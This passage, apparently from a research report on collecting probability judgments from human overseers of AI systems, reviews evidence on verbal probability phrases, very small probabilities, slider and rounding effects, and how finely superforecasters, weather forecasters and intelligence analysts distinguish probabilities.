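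Mandel and Irwin measured agreement in three ways: whether a participant's best estimate fell inside NATO's range, how far it was from the middle of that range, and how much of the participant's own range lay inside it. Agreement was higher with numbers than with words on all three measures, and adding words to the numbers made no reliable difference. Among people who had seen the full table, an average of 40% of the participant's range lay inside NATO's with words alone. The published averages imply about 73% for the two formats with numbers.

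With words alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, so half the readers drew almost no information from the phrase. Many answered exactly 50%, and about 11% of the words-only group gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people could not translate the phrase into a number. They scored no lower than other people on a test of numerical skill. An answer of 50% may therefore mean different things in different surveys, and it was apparently less informative here than in the dementia survey.

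These experiments measured how accurately readers understood the probability a writer meant. Participants who saw "60% to 90%" only had to repeat it, so their better scores are not evidence that they could judge probabilities more finely. But when overseers answer in words, developers face a similar problem of interpretation, because they have to turn "likely" into a number before they can score the answer or use it in training.

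Translating probability words into numbers can easily add more error than the coarseness of the words does. Across all four formats in the study by Wintle and colleagues, readers' best estimates had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". If the readers were right on average, this scatter would add 0.017 to the expected Brier score for "likely" and 0.043 for "unlikely". Even the smaller increase is ten times the loss from sorting probabilities into seven bins that everyone understands the same way.

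### Very small probabilities

People can't report a probability between 0% and 1% on a form that takes only whole percentages, and many don't use the whole percentages closest to 0% and 100% either. In each wave of the Health and Retirement Study, more than 80% of respondents never gave an answer from 1% to 4% or from 96% to 99%, so they would probably have reported a 1% risk as 0% or 5%. Odds can express much smaller risks, but asking for odds may also change people's answers by far more than rounding would.

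A striking example comes from research connected with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the chances of global disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as experts on the risks and superforecasters, people who had been in the top 2% in a year of the Good Judgment Project. The institute also put the questions to 912 college graduates, first asking for answers in percentages.

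A follow-up survey of the same sample asked people to state the chance as "1 in X", choosing the number X themselves. Before answering, they saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Group and format | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI |
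|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The college graduates' median probability of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. That drop is much larger than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

Asking for percentages may have made the first answers too high. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. People mostly see percentages used for moderate chances, as in elections, and odds used for tiny ones, as in lotteries. One commenter on the institute's announcement said that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of the risk of extinction and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, although the two are equal.

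Another commenter suspected that the examples had made the second answers too low. Someone who has just read about lightning strikes and newborns becoming president may assume the survey is about probabilities of that size. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was close to the rarest example, 1 in 10 million.

The format and the examples both changed between the two surveys, so their effects cannot be separated, and both could have contributed. The commenter who blamed the examples proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing more common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be to blame.

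The examples might also have helped people. Sun and colleagues argued that people can make finer distinctions when they compare one event with another, and the examples invite such comparisons. A 1 in 15 million chance of human extinction by 2100 would make it less likely than a particular newborn becoming president, while a 5% chance would make it 15,000 times as likely as dying from lightning. Asking people which of these statements they accept might show whether either number reflects what they believe.

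It is unclear how much the answer format affects specialists. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to matter less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but another comment pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude instead of six, it would still fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

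The institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, asking about the event can raise the estimate, whatever the answer format. The institute's plans after the tournament included developing and testing better ways to elicit small probabilities.

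The scoring rule determines how much a discrepancy like this matters. If the right probability is 5% and someone reports 1 in 15 million, the error adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score but 0.63 to the expected log score. An overseer's estimates of the risk of a disaster could depend almost entirely on the answer format, and someone who checked only the Brier score might never notice.

### Sliders, typed numbers and repeated answers

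Answer formats also differ in how easy each value is to give. *Touching beliefs* reports a study in Uttar Pradesh, India, in which 150 people expressed probabilities with 20 beans and another 150 used a touchscreen slider. Twenty beans allow only 21 answers, five percentage points apart. A slider allows many more, but people don't always stop it where they intended.

When Mandel and Irwin counted answers of 50%, they did a second count that included 49% and 51%, because their slider was so sensitive that someone aiming for 50% could easily land on either. A typed 51% is deliberate, but 51% on a slider may be a failed attempt at 50%. Slider data can therefore look finer than typed data even if the beliefs behind them are equally coarse.

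A slider's starting position can also make answers ambiguous. Mandel and Irwin's slider started at 0, so a person who meant 0% and a person who skipped the question would have left it in the same place. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, answers were not missing at random. According to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin's re-analysis of the data, 24% of the lowest estimates for "very unlikely" were missing, compared with 11% of those for "very likely". Some people may have thought the lowest possible value was zero and seen no need to enter it.

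An interviewer's presence may also affect rounding. *Video in Survey Interviews* compared live video interviews, recorded video questions and an ordinary web survey. More people gave at least one rounded number in live interviews than in either of the other formats, possibly because they felt they had to answer quickly. These were ordinary numerical questions, so the result may not apply to probabilities.

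Repeating a question is the most direct way to see how much of an answer is noise, but people tend to remember what they said. Of the 180 people in the dementia survey who had rounded and then gave a single number, 32% repeated their first answer exactly. Some may have had no better number, and others may have wanted to seem consistent. Forsgren and colleagues also found that people changed their answers much less often when moving the slider took more work. An overseer who repeats an answer may therefore not have judged the claim again.

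Inconsistencies are easier to find when the second question is worded differently. Mandel and Irwin asked participants for a best estimate and then for the lowest and highest probabilities that the analyst might have had in mind. About 19% gave a best estimate outside their own range. This share did not differ detectably with the format of the forecast, even when the forecast used numbers.

### Lost information and false detail

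Rounding probabilities to multiples of ten loses little information, and developers can recover much of that loss by averaging enough independent judgments. Errors from verbal phrases are harder to correct. If overseers use "likely" to mean about 70% and a developer records it as 75%, every such report is off by the same five points, and averaging cannot remove the error. If a form has to use phrases, printing the range next to each one should reduce the error, although Mandel and Irwin found that the numbers alone worked just as well.

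A single number also doesn't show how sure the person is of it. *Capturing richer information*, which studies survey answers given as ranges, points out that a mark in the middle of a scale can come from someone who is neutral or from someone who doesn't know. A range separates the two. An overseer who has weighed strong evidence on both sides might answer 45% to 55%, while one who knows nothing about the subject might answer 10% to 90%. The dementia survey suggests that many people would like the option of giving a range, but some people's answers fell outside their own ranges, so it is risky to treat the endpoints as exact.

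Sliders add false precision, but it is fairly harmless. An error of one percentage point adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. It causes problems only if someone treats the difference between 60% and 61% as meaningful, for example by using it to rank two answers that the overseer thought equally likely to be correct.

With open-ended odds, the false detail can span several orders of magnitude, and averaging does not settle which answer to use. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 17,000, which is more than 400 times smaller. Either average could be useful if the two answers were independent estimates with known errors. When the same group of people gives both answers and only the answer format differs, the result depends largely on the averaging method.

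## What forecasts lose when they are rounded

Rounding to seven bins worsens a calibrated forecaster's score very little. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so rounding may harm their scores even less, or may improve them. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding forecasts whose outcomes were known and scoring them again. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions all had yes-or-no answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

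### How much worse the scores became

Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, forecasts of 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. They rounded forecasts on a boundary, such as 50% with two bins, up or down at random.

For each question, the researchers calculated the percentage change in a group's average Brier score after rounding. If the score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss was 25%. They averaged these percentages over all the questions. They counted each question as one observation because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and treating all 888,328 forecasts as independent would have made the results look far too certain.

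| Group | Average Brier score | Loss with seven equal bins | Loss with three bins | Loss with two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding to two or three bins clearly reduced accuracy for every group. With seven equal bins, the median loss for all forecasters was 1.2%, which was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the average loss of 1.9% was not. The seven official ranges that US intelligence analysts use are narrower at the ends of the scale. Rounding to these ranges caused smaller average losses, 0.7% for all forecasters and 6.1% for superforecasters, and both were statistically reliable.

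(A later chapter by the same researchers, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, gives 10.4% instead of 40.4% for superforecasters. That looks like a misprint, since a set of slides by Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, also has 40.4%.)

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large because their scores were often close to zero. If someone gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding to seven bins changes the forecast to 7.1% and the score to 0.0051, a loss of about 5,000%. But 7.1% was still a good forecast, and rounding added only 0.005 to the score.

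Averaging percentage losses over questions gives a lot of weight to easy questions, where scores are close to zero. If a group scores 0.200 on a hard question and 0.001 on an easy one, and rounding raises these scores to 0.202 and 0.006, the losses are 1% and 500%, and the average loss is about 250%. But the group's average score rises only 3.5%, from 0.1005 to 0.1040. The median losses in the real data are less sensitive to easy questions, but they are still substantial. For superforecasters they were 10.2% with seven equal bins, 54.7% with three and 141.7% with two.

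An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), shows the effect of easy questions more clearly. It analysed 764,448 forecasts and picked out the "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed. On these, superforecasters' average loss from rounding to seven equal bins was 6,512%. That average excludes four questions on which every such forecast was 0%, because the percentage loss would have been infinite. Superforecasters' average loss was 37.7% with the lay-ups included and 22.3% without them.

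In the draft, rounding forecasts to seven equal bins made a group's score worse on 68% of questions and left it the same or better on the rest. Rounding to either three or two bins made the score worse on 86%.

Everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, so the results do not show how well people forecast when they can choose from only seven phrases. A coarse scale might make people think less carefully, or it might save them effort that they could spend on research. Friedman and colleagues point out that an experiment that randomly assigned some people to use the phrases would be hard to score, because nobody can tell whether "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%.

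### Where on the scale the losses fall

Friedman and colleagues also measured the loss for each of the seven equal bins. A 10% chance that an event will happen is the same forecast as a 90% chance that it will not, so the bins form matching pairs.

| Original forecast | All forecasters, average loss | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, average loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
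| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Superforecasters lost most from rounding at the ends of the scale, where their scores were closest to zero. But besides merging similar forecasts, rounding to midpoints moved the most extreme ones inward. With seven bins, the many forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% became 7.1% or 92.9%. When the original forecast was right, rounding had to worsen its score, even if the forecaster could not tell 0% from 5%.

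The researchers checked this by rounding each forecast to the average forecast in its bin instead of the bin's midpoint. According to the draft, the losses shrank for most groups but remained statistically reliable. So some of the loss came from moving forecasts to the midpoint, and some from merging forecasts that really differed.

The negative median in the top row means that on a typical question, rounding slightly improved the extreme forecasts of the tournament as a whole. Under the log score the improvement was larger, with a median of 7.5%. (For the log score, the researchers first replaced 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.)

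Overconfidence would explain this. Suppose rounding changes the forecasts for a group of events from 1% to 7.1%. This improves the expected Brier score if more than about 4.1% of the events happen, because the true frequency is closer to 7.1% than to 1%. Under the log score, the threshold is 3.2%. Rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts worse under both scores, which suggests that they had better reasons for being so sure.

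An overseer who says "1%" may therefore be giving useful detail or may be overconfident. We need to see the person's record with similar forecasts to tell which.

The draft also breaks down the losses by how far ahead people were forecasting. For forecasts made more than 83 days before a question closed, rounding to seven equal bins caused superforecasters an average loss of 10.3% and a median loss of 5.6%. For all forecasters, the average was 1.2% and the median 0.7%, and neither was statistically reliable.

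The evidence for fine distinctions is weakest for the longest forecasts, and even those were short by many standards. In the final data, people made the average forecast 76 days before the question closed. The tournament provides no evidence about questions that take years or decades to resolve, and no direct evidence about judgments of existing facts, such as whether an AI system's claim is true. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present than about the future, but they had no data to test this.

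### How many bins are enough

Friedman and colleagues defined a threshold called B* to estimate how fine a scale needs to be. They rounded the forecasts on a question to two bins, then three, and so on, each time testing whether rounding had made the typical score worse. B* is the smallest number of bins at which they could no longer detect a loss, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Across 375 questions, B* averaged 6.1, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and was above seven for 42% of the questions. In the draft, a question's topic and region explained very little of this variation. B* depended much more on how far the average forecast was from 50% and how much the forecasts varied.

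They also calculated B* for each person from that person's own forecasts. It averaged 11.3 for superforecasters (with a standard deviation of 5.6) and 3.8 for all 1,714 people in the draft.

The threshold, B*, depends heavily on how many forecasts there are to analyse, so we can't conclude from it that superforecasters have about eleven levels of probability in their minds and most people have about four. Mellers and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they treat B* as a rough guide to the minimum number of probability levels that a person can reliably tell apart.

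Consider an ideal forecaster who is perfectly calibrated, uses the whole scale evenly and never rounds. Rounding this person's forecasts to B equal bins costs an average of 1/(12B²) per forecast. Because outcomes are partly random, the measured cost varies between forecasts with a standard deviation of about 0.24/B. A simple one-sided test at the 5% level then has an even chance of detecting the loss when the number of independent forecasts is about

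22B².

That is about 1,060 forecasts for seven bins, 2,600 for eleven and 8,700 for twenty. The people in the tournament made an average of 485 forecasts each. With that many, the test would usually stop finding a loss at around five bins, even though the ideal forecaster can make distinctions of any size. (This is only a rough guide to the actual results, because Friedman and colleagues used a different test and real forecasts are neither independent nor evenly spread.)

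Friedman and colleagues' own results show the same dependence. Rounding an average individual's forecasts into more than about four bins caused no detectable loss, while rounding the whole group's forecasts into seven bins caused a reliable median loss. Combining many people's forecasts made small losses easier to detect. They acknowledge that people who answered more questions may have had higher thresholds partly because small losses were easier to detect in their forecasts too.

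B* can also be higher than the number of levels a person uses. A well-calibrated person who only answers 0%, 50% or 100% uses three levels. But rounding to seven bins would turn this person's 0% into 7.1%, and with enough forecasts the test would detect the loss of accuracy. B* is a lower bound on how many bins a scale needs before midpoint rounding does no harm, not a count of the levels a person distinguishes.

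People also use many more values than these thresholds suggest. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters entered an average of 22 different probabilities each in the second year of the tournament, and 30 in each of the next two years. A personal B* of four is not evidence that those distinctions were worthless, though some may have been. It is even harder to test whether an overseer's distinctions are useful, because few overseers will ever make a thousand judgments with known outcomes.

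### Which people lose the most

Friedman and colleagues used a regression to find which attributes predict a person's B*. The fullest version covers 1,307 people and estimates each attribute's effect while holding the others constant. For attributes that aren't yes-or-no, the table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

| Attribute | Change in B* | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
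| Being a superforecaster | +6.0 bins | Yes |
| More accurate forecasts (lower median Brier score) | +1.7 | Yes |
| More questions answered | +1.1 | Yes |
| An hour of training in probability | +0.65 | Yes |
| Working in a team | +0.5 | Yes |
| More revisions per question | +0.4 | No |
| More forecasts that are not multiples of ten | −0.1 | No |
| Higher score on a numeracy test | 0.0 | No |
| More education | 0.0 | No |

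Tests of abstract reasoning and thinking style did not reliably predict B* either. Removing these measures from the regression, along with numeracy and education, barely changed its fit. Friedman and colleagues conclude that organisations can improve the precision of their analysts' forecasts without recruiting unusually numerate people.

The training and teamwork results are the best support for this, because the tournament randomly assigned who received training and who worked in teams. The training covered basic methods, such as looking up how often similar events happen. Its estimated effect was modest, less than one bin.

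The result for numeracy is harder to interpret because the regression holds forecasting accuracy constant. If numerate people have a higher B* because they forecast more accurately, the regression attributes the difference to accuracy, not numeracy. Mellers and colleagues report that better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of numeracy and intelligence. But in the 2015 draft, the correlation between numeracy and B*, with nothing held constant, was only 0.08, compared with 0.02 for education and 0.24 for training. Numeracy and education therefore seem to have little effect on B*, even indirectly, though these volunteers were mostly well educated and the results might differ in a more varied group.

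The link between B* and accuracy is partly built into the method. Accurate forecasters often give probabilities near 0% or 100%, and moving those to the midpoint of a bin nearly always makes them worse. A high B* can therefore reflect confident forecasts that turned out right as well as fine distinctions in the middle of the scale. Friedman and colleagues correctly argue that the link is not automatic, since someone could separate likely events from unlikely ones well and still be unable to make finer distinctions.

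The large effect of being a superforecaster may also come partly from teamwork. The project chose these people for their accuracy and then put them in elite teams, a strategy that Barbara Mellers and others described in 2015 in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Their teammates' information and arguments may have helped them make finer forecasts.

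### The earlier rounding result

That 2015 paper is also the source of an often-repeated claim about how finely superforecasters can judge probabilities. Mellers and her co-authors used a different method, rounding forecasts to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 or 0.33, so that 12% became 10% under the first two rules and 0% under the third. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 leaves multiples of 10% unchanged, including 0% and 100%.

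Accounts disagree on how coarse rounding must be to make superforecasters less accurate. Econlib (2015) quotes the book *Superforecasting*, in which Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that superforecasters lost accuracy even from rounding to the nearest 0.05. Lewis, drawing on the research papers, writes in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that superforecasters did significantly worse after rounding to the nearest 0.10 but not to the nearest 0.05, and that other forecasters did not do significantly worse even at 0.10.

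Mellers and colleagues' chapter fits Lewis's version. They mention significant losses for superforecasters from rounding to 0.10 and 0.33 but do not claim one from rounding to 0.05. They conclude that superforecasters could reliably make at least 12 distinctions, one more than the 11 values that rounding to the nearest 0.10 allows.

The two versions may not conflict, because the book may describe a loss that was too small to be statistically significant in the paper. For a calibrated forecaster who uses every percentage, rounding to the nearest 0.05 adds only about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, which a test could easily miss. Finding no significant loss at 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters' finer distinctions are worthless, and the same is true of other forecasters at 0.10.

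The book also claims, in the passage that Econlib quotes, that forecasters who used multiples of ten were less accurate on average than those who used multiples of five, who were less accurate than those who used single percentages. Careful forecasters may both do more research and use finer numbers, so this pattern does not show that people would become more accurate by writing 62% instead of 60%. In the regression by Friedman and colleagues, using finer numbers did not predict a higher B* once other attributes were held constant.

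### The dispute over false precision

Many people object to a forecast like 62% because it seems to imply more knowledge than the forecaster has. Mellers and colleagues describe a principle from decision theory behind this objection: people should be only as precise as their ability to justify and express their beliefs allows. On this view, a forecaster who cannot justify choosing 62% over 60% should say 60%, or "a bit more likely than not".

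Lewis argues that rounding throws information away. Superforecasters probably can't reliably tell 42% from 43%, but events they put at 43% may still happen slightly more often than those they put at 42%. Someone who hesitates between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% can express this by saying 12%. If superforecasters' judgments really came in steps of five points, using values in between would add noise to their forecasts, and this would be one of the few things they do worse than other people.

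Lewis also doubts that people have a small number of evenly spaced levels and gain more as they become more skilled. It seems more plausible that their error shrinks gradually as they improve. The loss in the tournament grew with the width of the bins and the skill of the forecasters, as would be expected if error shrinks gradually. So rounding probably makes ordinary forecasters slightly less accurate too, even when no test detects the loss.

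Lewis goes further and says that rounding an informative estimate should never improve it. This is too strong, as the improvement in the extreme forecasts already suggests. Suppose a forecaster reports q, the midpoint of the bin is m, and events with that forecast happen with frequency p. Rounding changes the expected Brier score by

(m − p)² − (q − p)².

Now suppose that within the bin, the frequency rises by b percentage points for each point that the forecast rises, so that p = m + b(q − m). If b = 1, the forecaster is calibrated within the bin. If b = 0, differences within the bin are worthless. The change in the score is then

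(2b − 1)(q − m)².

Rounding therefore makes the score worse only if b is above ½. Suppose the midpoint is 50%, and events that a forecaster puts at 56% happen 52% of the time, so b is ⅓. Compared with reporting 52%, reporting 56% worsens the score by 0.0016, while rounding to 50% worsens it by only 0.0004, so rounding helps. But the digits contained information, since a reader who knew the forecaster's record could turn 56% into 52% and score better than with either number.

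The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly answering different questions. A coarse scale can protect against a forecaster who exaggerates small differences when someone will use the forecast exactly as reported, but it is better to collect finer forecasts when someone can correct them first. Developers who train on overseers' judgments can often make such corrections, provided they have enough questions with known answers.

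A more practical objection is that the gain is too small to matter. Lewis considers an official deciding whether to fund famine prevention in South Sudan, who guesses that the chance of famine is 12%. Rounding this to 10% lowers the estimated benefit by a sixth. If that would reverse the decision, one might say the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Lewis replies that the official should then try to improve the estimate and, if that is impossible, still use 12%, because it is slightly more accurate on average.

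Small differences can also add up over time. Friedman and colleagues' draft gives the example of an analyst who puts a policy's chance of working at 30% and then receives slightly encouraging news. The analyst can raise the estimate to 32%, but no verbal category would change. After several such reports, the estimate could have moved a long way, while an analyst who thinks in categories would have to remember each change that was too small to cross a boundary.

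None of this shows readers how much to trust a number. Lewis suggests stating that separately, by saying how far the estimate would probably move with more work. For example, one forecaster might say "12%, but five more hours of research would probably change it by six points", while another might say 12% after weeks of research and expect it to move by only one point. Rounding both answers to 10% would hide that difference and make both estimates less precise.

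In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave probabilities from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. These numbers revealed a disagreement that the CIA's original phrase, "strong possibility", had hidden, though Obama wondered whether they also "disguised uncertainty". When he asked about the disagreement, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, explained that his estimate of 60% was lower than a colleague's 95% because of the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons. The numbers were useful because they led to that explanation, whether or not anyone could have justified choosing 60% over 65%.

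### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding is an awkward way to measure how much detail forecasts contain. With few forecasts, the score can go up and down as the bins change, because rounding sometimes moves a forecast towards the outcome by luck. Equal bins can also merge very different forecasts near the ends of the scale. Twenty bins would merge 96% with 99.99% but separate 54% from 56%.

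One alternative is to convert each forecast to log-odds, add random noise with an average of zero, convert the result back to a probability and score it. An analyst does this many times, averages the scores, then repeats the process with more noise. The less noise it takes to make the average score noticeably worse, the more precise the forecasts are supposed to be.

This method gives a smooth decline and treats the difference between 99% and 99.9% as large. But it has a serious flaw under the log score, because the expected damage does not depend on the outcomes. For example, a forecast of 62% has log-odds of 0.49. Adding or subtracting 0.5 with equal probability changes the forecast to either 73% or just under 50%. On average, the log score gets worse by 0.029 whether or not the event happens.

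A forecast's log score if the event happens and its log score if the event does not happen always differ by the log-odds. Adding noise with an average of zero to the log-odds leaves their average unchanged, so it must worsen both scores equally on average. Two people who give the same set of forecasts will therefore lose the same amount of score on average, even if one is an expert and the other is guessing. Adding such noise directly to probabilities and using the Brier score has the same problem, because the noise raises the average penalty by its variance whether or not the event happens.

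Rounding does not have this flaw, because the accuracy it loses depends on b, which measures how well differences between forecasts match differences in what happens. A cleaner test would estimate b directly by checking whether, within a narrow range of forecasts such as 55% to 65%, events with higher forecasts happened more often. This would show whether the detail is informative, without moving any forecast to a midpoint or assuming that the forecaster is calibrated.

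The test needs a lot of data. If events forecast at 60% and 62% happen at exactly those rates, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,200 independent forecasts at each value to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Combining data from many narrow ranges would reduce the number needed at any one value.

The rounding results from Friedman, Mellers and their co-authors all come from the Good Judgment Project, so they do not replicate one another. Forecasting enthusiasts have tried the rounding and noise methods on more recent forecasts from Metaculus and similar sites, but they used arbitrary cutoffs for a noticeable loss. Estimating b on those forecasts would be a better replication, especially for questions that took more than a year to resolve.

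## Whether experts and trained judges draw finer distinctions

Superforecasters lost far more accuracy than other people did when their forecasts were rounded, so some judges evidently draw finer distinctions than others. These judges may know more about the subject, have had more practice with quick feedback, have learned some probability theory, or have teammates who correct them. Developers who want better overseers need to know which of these matters, because hiring a specialist costs much more than giving someone an hour of training.

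### Weather forecasters

Few people have practised judging probabilities as much as weather forecasters. The US National Weather Service has issued the chance of rain nationwide since 1965, and its forecasters soon learn whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature.

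*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports an experiment in St. Louis in which 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges around the city. They could use 13 values: the multiples of ten and two values between 0% and 10%. In 80% of the 771 sets of forecasts, all five gauges got the same value. This need not reflect coarse judgment, because it rained either at all five gauges or at none in 87.5% of the 12-hour periods, so there was rarely a difference to detect. The average probability for each gauge was within about one percentage point of how often it rained there, though low probabilities tended to be slightly too high and high ones slightly too low. Because 45% was not a permitted value, the experiment can't show whether these forecasters could have told 40% from 45%.

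The same people did much worse when they judged the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges. This chance can't be lower than the chance at any single gauge, but in 59 sets they put it lower. Their forecasts averaged 24%, while it rained somewhere in the area in 33% of the periods. They knew just as much about the weather for this question, and the definitions were on their response sheets. They probably lacked practice at judging rain over an area, since their official forecasts gave the chance of rain at a point.

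Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, give a more direct test of whether an experienced forecaster's distinctions mean anything. The memo's senior author, who had worked with rain probabilities for two decades, made forecasts using only six values, from 0% to 90%. On 273 occasions when the Weather Service's statistical guidance gave a 30% chance of rain, his own forecasts divided the cases further:

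| His forecast when the guidance was 30% | Number of forecasts | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 14% |
| 30% | 197 | 37% |
| 50% | 38 | 53% |
| 70% | 3 | 67% |

His distinctions clearly carried information that the guidance lacked, but he was also using output from a newer weather model, so not all of that information came from his own judgment.

Sangster and Manker wanted the Weather Service to reduce its 12 or 13 probability values to six, partly because it takes many forecasts of 40% to find out whether the event happens 40% of the time. To estimate how much this would worsen the forecasts, they compared versions of the computer guidance with 12 values and with six. The 12-value version's Brier score was only 0.4% to 1.6% better, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were. This roughly matches the rounding formula, which predicts that going from 20-point bins to ten-point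 bins should improve a calibrated forecaster's score by about 1.5%.

Even well-practised forecasters may not report what they believe. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 Weather Service forecasters, and about half said their impressions of how the public interprets the numbers affected their forecasts. Some shifted their probabilities towards a definite yes or no, and others towards the long-run average.

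Software can also distort forecasters' probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but when the forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect that the channel's editing procedure caused this bias at the low end. Meteorologists changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm adjusted the probability to fit. Bickel and Kim still credit the meteorologists with considerable skill, because calibration was much worse for forecasts seven or more days ahead, which people rarely edited.

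### Intelligence analysts and physicians

Intelligence analysts get slower and vaguer feedback. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts from 2005 to 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast one of nine probabilities: 0%, 10%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Outside experts later coded whether the events had happened.

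The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always gave the overall frequency. If we pick one event that happened and one that did not, there is a 94% chance that the analysts gave the first a higher probability (counting ties as half). The figure was 95% for senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years' experience in the unit, and 91% for junior analysts.

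The analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that calibration was best if they multiplied the log-odds of every forecast by 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. This reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Moving each forecast to the nearest of the nine permitted values worked almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points. So the analysts' main problem was which value they chose, not how few they had. Correcting the forecasts lowered the Brier score by about 0.014, while a scale this coarse should cost a calibrated forecaster only about 0.001. (The nearest-value version turns 90% into 100%, which would be disastrous under the log score if one such event failed to happen. Mandel and Barnes also fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts.)

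These scores are hard to compare with those of other groups. Mandel and Barnes report that the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned of "apple-orange comparisons" in their reply, *Judging political judgment*. The analysts chose what to forecast, and the main analysis left out the one-fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous cases as partly or half right raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

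A manager also reviewed each forecast, and colleagues often commented on it, so we can't tell how much of the analysts' performance came from their knowledge and how much came from teamwork and having to defend a number to a sceptical manager.

Physicians get feedback that is harder to learn from, because they act on their own forecasts. Mandel and Barnes point out that a physician whose patient recovers is unlikely to question the original prognosis, even if it was overconfident. An overseer who rejects an AI system's plan has a similar problem, because nobody finds out what the plan would have done. Medical knowledge also doesn't guarantee good probability estimates, as the physicians' answers about mammograms showed, though solving a word problem is different from assessing a patient.

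### Bias, information and noise

The Good Judgment Project offers better evidence on causes because it assigned training and teamwork at random. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used its data in *Bias, Information, Noise* to study why some groups were more accurate. Their BIN model divides a forecaster's errors into three parts, which they illustrate with a coin.

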